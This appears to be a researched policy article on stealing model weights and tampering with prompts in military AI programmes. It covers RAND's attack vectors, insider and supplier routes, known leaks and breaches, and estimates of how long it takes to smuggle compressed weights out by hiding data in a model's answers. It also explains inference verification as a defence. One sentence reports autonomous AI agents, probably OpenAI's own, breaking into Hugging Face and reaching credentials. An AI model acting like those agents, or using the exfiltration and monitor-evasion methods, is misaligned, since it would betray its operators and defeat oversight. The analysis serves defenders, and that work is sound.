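# Stolen model weights and tampered prompts in defence AI programmes

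## What a defence AI programme consists of and what can be stolen or altered

Armed forces use large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time, to search records, summarise intelligence and draft plans. Most of the public detail comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense (DoD, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) gives commercial chatbots to its staff and runs language models inside its targeting software. An adversary can attack such a programme without going near a weapon, either by getting access to the model file and copying it or by getting access to the text written to guide the model and changing it.

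### The parts of a language-model system

A language model is a long calculation with a great many fixed numbers in it. Those numbers are the model weights. Training sets them, and together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation) they are enough to run the model. If θ stands for the weights and x for all the text in front of the model, each step computes

p(next fragment | x, θ),

the probability of every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the end of x and repeats the step. So an attacker who wants to change the output has to change θ, x or the software, while an attacker who wants the model itself needs only θ and the architecture. On disk θ is unremarkable: seventy billion weights at two bytes each come to 140 gigabytes.

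A developer first produces base weights, which can serve any customer. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, turns these into fine-tuned weights. These may be a full-sized new file or a small add-on, often a hundredth of the size or less, that the software combines with the base file when it loads the model.

The text x comes from several sources. The operator writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. Tool descriptions tell the model which outside functions it may call, such as a stock lookup. A search step adds retrieved documents, which are passages from a library that seem relevant to the question. The chat template then joins all of this into one string, with markers showing where the operator's words stop and the user's begin. The model receives only this string, and the markers separate instructions from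 quoted text.

Permissions are settings in the surrounding software that determine whether a tool call goes through, regardless of what text the model has produced. Configuration means the settings and text, other than the weights, that shape the model's behaviour: the system prompt, the template, tool descriptions, permissions and any rules files. Retrieved documents are ordinary data, not configuration, but they end up in the same string as the system prompt. This makes prompt injection possible, where somebody hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

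Policy lists do not always include all these components. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* lists seven data components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and two kinds of software connection (application programming interfaces and software development kits). It warns against policy that focuses on one component at a time, and identifies weights as the current focus. It does not list the system prompt separately, though the prompt could be counted as part of the interfaces.

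### An invented logistics assistant

Suppose a brigade wants an assistant that answers questions about spare parts, reconciles supply updates and drafts transport requests. These tasks are realistic, since ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists nearly the same ones among the potential uses of the military edition of ChatGPT. The assistant is invented, and the access rights below are inferences from how such systems ordinarily work, not observations of any defence programme.

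The model developer trains the base weights and delivers them to a cloud host. An integrator, the contractor that turns a general model into a military product, fine-tunes the weights on maintenance manuals and old requisitions. The integrator also writes the system prompt and connects two tools, one that looks up stock and one that files a transport request. The brigade first uses the assistant on an unclassified network. A second copy goes to a classified network, where the library includes unit locations and deployment dates. A smaller version runs on a rugged laptop without a connection.

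| Stop | Weights | Configuration | Retrieved documents | Running software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Read: staff and machines with access to the training cluster. Write: the training pipeline and whoever approves a release | Read and write: the team that sets the chat template and defaults | None yet | Read: engineers. Write: engineers, and the maintainers of outside code they import |
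| Cloud host | Read: the serving machines and their administrators. Write: anyone able to replace the stored file | Read and write: administrators of the control plane, the layer that configures everything on the platform | Read and write: storage administrators, once the library arrives | Read and write: the host's engineers |
| Integrator | Read: the fine-tuning team, if the contract lets it hold the file. Write: the same team, through fine-tuning | Read and write: the integrator's developers | Read and write: whoever builds the library | Read and write: developers and their build system |
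| Unclassified network | Read and write: host administrators, no ordinary user | Read: administrators, and users who coax the text out of the model. Write: administrators, and users for agents they make themselves | Read: users with the right permission. Write: anyone who may file a document, suppliers included | Read and write: network and host administrators |
| Classified network | Read: cleared administrators. Write: whoever brings in an approved update | Read: cleared administrators and, by coaxing, users. Write: cleared administrators, and whoever prepared the update outside | Read: cleared users. Write: cleared staff and automatic feeds | Read: cleared administrators. Write: the same people, through updates |
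| Field device | Read: anyone who holds the laptop and defeats its encryption. Write: the unit's maintainer, or a captor who gets that far | The same people | The same people, plus the user | The same people |

Using a model does not give someone access to its weights, so a logistician can question the assistant all day without reaching the weight file. In ordinary serving, however, the weights are held decrypted in the memory of the machines that run the model, so an administrator of those machines is much better placed to reach them than any soldier.

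What the integrator holds depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. With a closed model, it may send its training examples to the host and receive only the right to use the fine-tuned model. With an open-weight model, it holds the whole model. Anyone can download the base weights, so the only weights worth stealing are the fine-tuned ones, which contain whatever the model learned from the requisitions.

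The retrieved documents have by far the most writers. For example, a parts supplier that has never heard of the assistant can get text into the model's input by sending the brigade a bulletin.

They also make the assistant's answers worth reading. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, who works for a security vendor, describes a similar hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information. Asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in security, but his reasoning holds regardless. DoD's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* recommends that owners review their systems' outputs, at least at every re-authorisation,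 and decide whether the system needs a different security categorisation, a rating of how much harm a breach could do.

The classified network is probably the stop that best protects against unauthorised reading. The guide describes how a model can inherit protections from the infrastructure layer beneath it, so a model on a well-guarded network gets some of that network's protection. This doesn't help if somebody altered a prompt at the integrator before the transfer, because the altered prompt arrives with the approved update and is then protected like everything else.

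Filling in such a table for a real system can be hard. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a memo by the Army's chief technology officer about a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies. The officer called the system a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since mitigated the problem.

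### Theft as a loss of confidentiality, tampering as a loss of integrity

The DoD guide takes its security objectives from federal law, which defines confidentiality as preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. The guide treats these two as the usual priorities for AI systems. It adds availability because a model that provides timely information during an operation has to be running.

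Theft of the assistant's weights is a loss of confidentiality. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the assistant answers exactly as it did before. The harm comes later and elsewhere, from what the holder does with the copy, and the brigade cannot get that copy back by repairing its own systems.

Tampering is a loss of integrity. For example, someone with write access at the integrator could change one line of the system prompt, causing the assistant to rank certain requests as low priority. Shipments would arrive late even though no secret had left the network, and a technician who inspected the model file would find nothing wrong because the weights would be unchanged. Once someone spotted the altered line, restoring the old text would take a minute, but working out which decisions it had affected would take much longer.

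A checksum of the model's weights, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, will show whether someone has altered the weights, which is also an integrity loss. It will not show whether someone has copied the weights or edited a prompt, because neither act changes the weights file. Defenders have to look for signs of theft in access logs and outgoing traffic, and for signs of prompt tampering by comparing the text that reached the model with the text that somebody approved.

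Each loss can also make the other worse. An adversary with a stolen copy of the model can test prompt changes in private before trying them on the real system, and an adversary who has only read the prompt knows which instructions to work around. Both points are inferences, though fairly safe ones.

### Maven, GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The Maven Smart System gathers satellite imagery, drone footage and other data, and helps analysts identify targets. Toh notes that Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery. According to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, the contract ceiling reached $1.3 billion in May 2025. The article also reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in March 2026 that Maven would become a program of record by the end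 of September, which would bring it stable long-term funding. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

Anthropic's Claude was one of the models inside Maven until the autumn of 2026. The effort to remove it provides the best public information about how a fielded military AI system is configured. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Prompts are thus working parts of a targeting platform, and they do not simply carry over when the model's weights change.

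The removal followed a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the federal definition: the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Published accounts of the dispute describe no tampering with Claude, though the definition could suggest it. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, a month after a California judge had sided with Anthropic against broader restrictions.

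On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC report in which people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. That was more than a month past the department's six-month deadline. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. He was describing his own company's product, but Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

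According to Sankar, Claude has been replaced by models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and by open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The people who build an application choose its model. The suppliers are public, but the model used for each job inside Maven is not, and it may change from month to month.

GenAI.mil is a portal that offers chatbots to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by July 2026 the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and that all three chatbots are cleared for Impact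 Level 5, the department's highest cloud tier for sensitive but unclassified data.

A custom agent is normally a set of instructions, often with files attached, added to a model that many other agents share. GenAI.mil therefore has a handful of models to protect from theft and, if its agents follow the usual pattern, roughly a hundred thousand prompts to protect from alteration, many of them written by people with no security training.

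According to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the department announced separate agreements for classified networks on 1 May 2026, with eight companies to run their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the tiers for classified information. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Edwards's article says GenAI.mil was already hosting most of these companies' tools at those levels in July. But it also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as looking forward to taking the portal to higher classification levels, so the claim about hosting more likely describes the May agreements. His office, which supports Maven, has been called the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes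 continue unchanged.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a theft of model weights from a defence programme, or tampering with the prompt of a fielded military system. Evidence of how either attack works comes mostly from commercial incidents and laboratory experiments. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that defence programmes are safe, because a military that lost weights from a classified network would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. It might not even know about the theft, since copying a file leaves the original intact.

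## How model weights are stolen

To steal model weights, an attacker has to reach a machine that holds them, gain the ability to read the file and get a copy out. Public work on the subject largely begins with *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists 38 attack vectors, meaning any methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, including those that involve no computer. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. It kept a method on the list if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The study covered commercial developers of the most capable models, so its findings apply to defence programmes only by inference.

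### RAND's attack vectors and attacker classes

RAND sorted the 38 methods into nine categories.

| Category | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Makes a machine carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Gets hold of a password, key or login that belongs to a legitimate user |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks or forges the encryption, authentication or permissions that decide who gets in |
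| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Goes round it, for example through a forgotten backup or a misconfigured store |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits flaws in machine-learning software, tricks a model into running code, or reconstructs a model from its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crosses an air gap (the separation of a network from the internet), taps a line, or reads the signals that equipment gives off |
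| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Reaches the hardware, by anything from a planted USB stick to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupts a product, a piece of code or a vendor that the target relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, deceives, threatens or plants a person with access |

Some AI-specific methods don't require access to the weights file. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many questions and infers the weights from the answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models this way, but RAND's experts disagreed on whether anyone could recover a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's outputs, so the second model imitates the first but does not have the same weights.

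A developer cannot make up for neglecting one category of attack by spending heavily on defence against another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. For example, excellent software security will not protect the weights if a spare copy is stored on an unguarded server.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the theft of research techniques, uses the same definitions.

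| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access |
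| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. A top cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The class a defence programme faces depends on how badly an adversary wants its model. A targeting system seems more likely to face an OC5 operation than an assistant that looks up spare parts, but this is a guess, because states do not publish their priorities.

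The experts then scored the feasibility of each method for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only commonplace protections. If a method exists to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. They scored each class by its most capable attacker, which matters most for OC3 because it includes both professional criminals and disgruntled employees. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so the score is not the probability of losing the model. Repeated attempts would have a higher chance of success than the single operation scored.

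Eight of the 38 methods got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5. RAND's descriptions suggest that only states can do things like stockpile dozens of zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker), break a foundational encryption scheme, or seize a data centre with soldiers. Many other methods are cheap. RAND found a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of a computer, and a $400-a-month service that gets past common forms of multifactor authentication (a second check after the password).

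The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about weak attackers. They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, the attacker classes that most worry a ministry of defence, and especially about zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use, sounds or radio emissions. They agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific methods was very uncertain.

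They also shared a concern about insiders. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That rating concerns research ideas, which can leak in a conversation at a party. A weight file is too large to memorise, so an insider who wants one still has to move a large amount of data.

### Stolen credentials, an insider and a compromised supplier

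An integrator and a cloud host hold the fine-tuned weights of the hypothetical logistics assistant described earlier. The attacks below follow the general pattern of cases that RAND collected from outside AI.

An attacker who relies on stolen credentials starts by working out who administers the integrator's servers. The attacker might trick one of these people into logging in to a fake page, or find a key that somebody left in published code. The first account will rarely open the weight store, but it may open a shared folder or a test server that contains other credentials. The attacker moves from one account to the next until one of them can read the weights. In the breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, the intruder began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The intruder recorded the employee's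 keystrokes and used the password to reach the company's sensitive material.

RAND's interviewees were particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which let a few people in operations or legal departments bypass normal controls in an emergency. Theft using any stolen credential is hard for defenders to spot because the last steps look like an administrator's routine work.

Keys for AI systems are also exposed in public. In 2023 the firm Lasso Security searched Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, and found at least 1,500 exposed access tokens that opened more than 700 business accounts. According to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*, the researchers took more than 10,000 private models during the test, without needing to exploit a software flaw.

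An insider can skip most of this. One of the integrator's engineers opens the weight file every day to fine-tune it, so reading it sets off no alarm and only copying it is unusual. A foreign service doesn't have to persuade such an engineer to betray the country, because, as RAND points out, the recruiter can pretend to be anyone. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a supposed safety group, while one who needs money might get a consulting offer to try out a new product. The recruiter can start with a small request that looks harmless, then use the engineer's compliance as blackmail to get the next one. Some insiders mean no harm and copy a file to a laptop just to work at home.

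An attacker who goes through a supplier looks for one that is connected to the integrator but has weaker defences. This might be a contractor that monitors the servers, or a volunteer who maintains a code library that the model software imports. The attacker gets into the supplier's systems and waits for the next update or support session. Code delivered this way can run on the machines that serve the model, within reach of the decrypted weights.

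This kind of attack has hit government departments. In the SolarWinds hack, intruders tampered with widely used network software, which affected the Pentagon and the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. Hackers also used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to get into the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, where they reached tens of millions of background-check records. Neither case involved model weights. In machine learning, somebody replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, with a malicious one that extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it.

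### Routes particular to defence: spare copies, transfer media and captured devices

A commercial developer can keep its weights in a few data centres and sell access over the internet. OpenAI described an arrangement like this in October 2023, when it said that it distributed unreleased weights to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A classified network cannot connect to the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights has to be installed inside it. Eight companies have agreements to run their products on American classified networks, so the number of places that hold weights has presumably grown, as has the number of administrators who could read them. Integrators' fine-tuned versions, test copies and backups add further copies. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate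 attack vector. One of its examples is a laptop holding personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel, which was stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Security flaws at AI hosting companies have exposed customers' private models before. Researchers at the security company Wiz spent about a year testing Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run models for others. They uploaded malicious models, broke out of the software partitions meant to separate customers, and reached other people's private models and data. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they accessed millions of confidential items and that the providers then fixed the flaws. The classified clouds have fewer and better-vetted tenants, which should make this kind of attack harder.

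Networks without an internet connection, known as air-gapped networks, still need updates, which people often carry in on portable drives. This route has been observed in a defence setting, although not for stealing weights. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected US Department of Defense networks from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. RAND also cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to attack air-gapped networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Air-gapped networks can also connect to the internet by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks that check for such contact had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

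The size of a weights file affects how it can be stolen. Researchers have made isolated computers transmit data through side channels such as speakers and cables, but many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way. A side channel could still leak the encryption key, and someone else could then carry out the encrypted file. A pocket-sized drive easily holds a 140-gigabyte model, and using one avoids any cap on network traffic.

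Capture by an enemy is the form of theft with the fewest commercial parallels. The logistics assistant's laptop must be able to decrypt its weights without outside help. Encryption protects the weights well if the laptop is switched off and the password is kept elsewhere. If the enemy takes the laptop while it is running, the key may still be in memory. Researchers have recovered keys by chilling memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that their contents survive a restart. RAND thinks that breaking into purpose-built security hardware takes a large organisation, but that skilled states can do it. A captor also has months to try, and nobody can revoke what is already on the device.

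How much an enemy could learn from a captured laptop depends on which model the army deployed on it. A model that fits on a rugged laptop is smaller and weaker than the one in the data centre, but it may have been trained on the same requisitions. Every unit with the same release has an identical file, so capturing one laptop is enough to get the model they all use.

### The documented cases

The best-known losses of weights involved people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it closely resembled the models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed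 version of an older model. RAND counts these as one known case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Both leaks came to light because the leaker published the file. The Mistral case is more instructive for a defence programme, because a customer with a licensed copy is in much the same position as an integrator.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, though his prosecution is sometimes cited as a case of stolen weights. According to the indictment of March 2024, he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account. He did this for about a year from May 2022 without Google noticing. When the company spotted a later upload in December 2023, Ding said that he wanted a record of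 his work. Google found the earlier copying only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Weights would have been harder to move this way because they are too large to paste into a notes application. But the case shows how long an insider could keep copying files undetected, even at a company with a very large security budget.

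Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, is the closest public case to outsiders breaking in and reaching weights. It suffered two breaches in the autumn of 2026. In the first, an intruder used the company's internal credentials to access "environment variables used in evaluation jobs", settings that often contain passwords and keys. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It later corrected this, saying the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

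The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. By the next day the intruder was running unauthorised workloads on the development systems, which Fireworks noticed the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the intruder reached tens of thousands of files. It also says the partly built models were part of the first breach. Inc. Russia's summary of a 9 November company statement lists model weights, datasets and billing details among the compromised information, but does not say whether the models were finished.

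There is little doubt that some of the data was stolen. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that the attackers obtained chat transcripts of people who used the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that someone stole their personal data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that the intruder had used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. The accounts are less clear about whether any models were stolen, and use the words "impact", "access" and "compromise". The reasonable reading is that an intruder could have copied unfinished customer models, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that one did.

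The apparent motive also suggests that the models were incidental to the attack. Fireworks believes the attackers wanted money, and TechRadar reports that the company sees the affair as LLMjacking, which means running AI models at someone else's expense and selling the access. A criminal who wants computing time has little use for another company's half-trained model, although he might still sell it to someone who could use it. The published accounts do not name any defence customer.

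### How common theft is

Few cases of theft had come to light, according to a Reuters report on letters that the American congressman Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026. Other sources suggest more activity, but they often describe something other than stolen weights. Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that attackers increasingly target AI assets. In one of Google's examples, relayed by TechRadar, a Chinese group hijacked its victims' AI services and cost them more than $100,000. This gave the group use of the services but not a copy of a model. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, claimed in a 2025 report that somebody had stolen intellectual property from a data centre. This is a single claim, and the intellectual property may have been designs or code rather than weights.

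Attackers do break into companies that hold models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July attack by a system of autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. They reached internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

What a low count proves depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose each theft has a probability q of being both noticed and disclosed, and that thefts come to light independently. The chance that n thefts all stay hidden is then

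(1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a theft becomes public, is 50%, ten thefts would leave an empty public record only about 0.1% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence of safety. If q is 5%, ten thefts would leave an empty record 60% of the time, so it would be hard to tell ten thefts from none. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured q.

When a state steals model weights, the chance that the theft is discovered and made public is probably low. RAND says that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The chance is lower still for a defence programme, because the programme is secret and copying the weights leaves the original intact.

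The known cases also all involved activity that others could see. The leakers of LLaMA and miqu put the weights on the internet, the intruder at Fireworks ran visible workloads, and Ding appeared before investors. An intelligence service that wanted to study a military model in private would do none of these things.

There are reasons to think the true number of thefts is also fairly small. Strong open-weight models are free to download, which lowers the reward for stealing one, and an adversary may prefer to use its best zero-days on something it cannot get any other way. Stolen weights that circulate widely also tend to come to light, as miqu did within days. The short public record is therefore reasonable evidence that there is no busy black market in stolen models. It is much weaker evidence that no state has quietly taken a few, and fine-tuned military weights are among the more likely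 targets.

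## Moving stolen weights out over a network, and limiting it

A thief who can read the weights on a server still has to copy them elsewhere, which is slow over a network because the file is so big. The weights of a large commercial model can run to terabytes, far more than a server that sends out paragraphs of text would normally transmit. Defenders can cap outgoing traffic to slow the transfer further and give themselves more time to notice it. The published evidence on how well this works consists of calculations and laboratory experiments on commercial-style systems. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a thief smuggling weights out inside a model's answers, whether from a defence programme or from a company.

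### How long the transfer takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an intruder who controls a server that answers users' questions and can read the decrypted weights there, but cannot plug in a drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and stops anything that doesn't look like a normal answer. The intruder therefore hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers, a practice known as steganography, and has them sent to accounts that he controls. The number of days he needs is

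T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

and the chance that he finishes undetected is

(1 − p)^T.

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the size of the model in bits, before compression.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the number of bits the server sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts that receive data for the thief each day.
- s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data.
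- p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day.

Brown and colleagues call c a compression ratio, but their formula works only if c is the compressed size divided by the original size. A file compressed to a sixteenth of its size therefore has c = 1/16, not the 16 that many readers would expect. Their own estimate uses c = 1/32 in this sense. The second expression raises the chance of going undetected for one day to the power T. Any detection before the last day counts as a failure, because Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

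The paper applies the formula to a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that at most 200,000 accounts work for the thief, that at most a tenth of the output can be used to hide data, and that the chance of detection is 0.1% a day. Multiplying the paper's estimates, with both upper limits, gives the fastest transfer for each kind of service.

| What the average user receives each day | Whole model | Compressed to 1/32 |
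|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If a service outputs only text, a thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting the whole model out undetected, or 83% if the model is compressed. The kind of output matters even more than compression. A service that streams video sends so much data that the size of the weights hardly protects them. Text-only assistants, such as the logistics assistant described earlier, are in the top row.

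The shortest times in the table are probably too short. The formula keeps p the same however much the thief sends, but a server that sends terabytes in an afternoon is easier to spot than one that sends a little each day. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compress the model on the compromised server, which a defender might notice.

### What compression costs the thief

Companies often compress their models to a half or a quarter of the usual size to make them cheaper to run, and the compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress a stolen model much further, because he can repair the damage later with more training on his own machines.

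Brown and colleagues tested how much further models can be compressed when they don't have to run straight away. They used two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each parameter normally takes 16 bits. After compressing and repairing the models, they measured them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they used AQLM, an established method for compressing models that have to run straight away.

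| Model and its uncompressed MMLU score | Bits per parameter | Compressed, then repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B: 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B: 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The repair used a billion tokens (fragments of text), about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random numbers given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge in the repaired model came from the compressed weights.

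The result for the larger model is much less alarming. At 1.52 bits it scored 14.5 points above AQLM but 22 points below the original. It also scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a thief would have done better on this test by downloading that smaller model for free. However, the larger model got only a twentieth as much repair training, and more might have recovered some of the loss.

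Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might be compressed 160-fold. They inferred this from the error in the weights (how far the compressed numbers differ from the originals), which stayed small down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They lacked the resources to test the compressed model on any tasks, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. They also take the weight errors as evidence that larger models are easier to compress. Their MMLU scores don't show this, although the unequal repair makes the two Qwen2 models hard to compare. Defenders can reasonably plan for sixteenfold compression, but there is little evidence yet for 160-fold.

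Training a model to resist compression doesn't seem to help much. When Brown and colleagues tried it, compression became only 3 to 10% harder. They also studied a defence that keeps rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo the rearrangement, though recovering a whole model at once was difficult in their tests.

### Checking answers by running them again

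Another approach is to reduce s, the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes inference verification for this, which checks that an answer came from the model that is supposed to have produced it.

The software that picks each token uses random-looking numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, a second run should produce almost the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and a second run can reveal the changes. The check works as follows:

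1. The gateway between the model server and its users records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the recorded prompt and answer, using the recorded seed. It can check every position in one pass because the answer already exists, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer again.
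4. It estimates how likely an honest run would have been to pick each token, and flags those that an honest run would almost certainly not have picked.
5. Security staff review the flags. They can slow down a suspicious account, isolate the machine that produced the answer or open an investigation.

The check can't require an exact match because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token the model chooses. In experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. A careful thief can still send a small amount of data despite the check by choosing between these tokens.

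Rinberg and colleagues measured this channel on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, making the theft at least 200 times slower. They calculated this limit by counting how many tokens would have passed the check at each position. The limit therefore applies to any method of hiding data that the check covers, and they expect real attacks to send less data than it allows.

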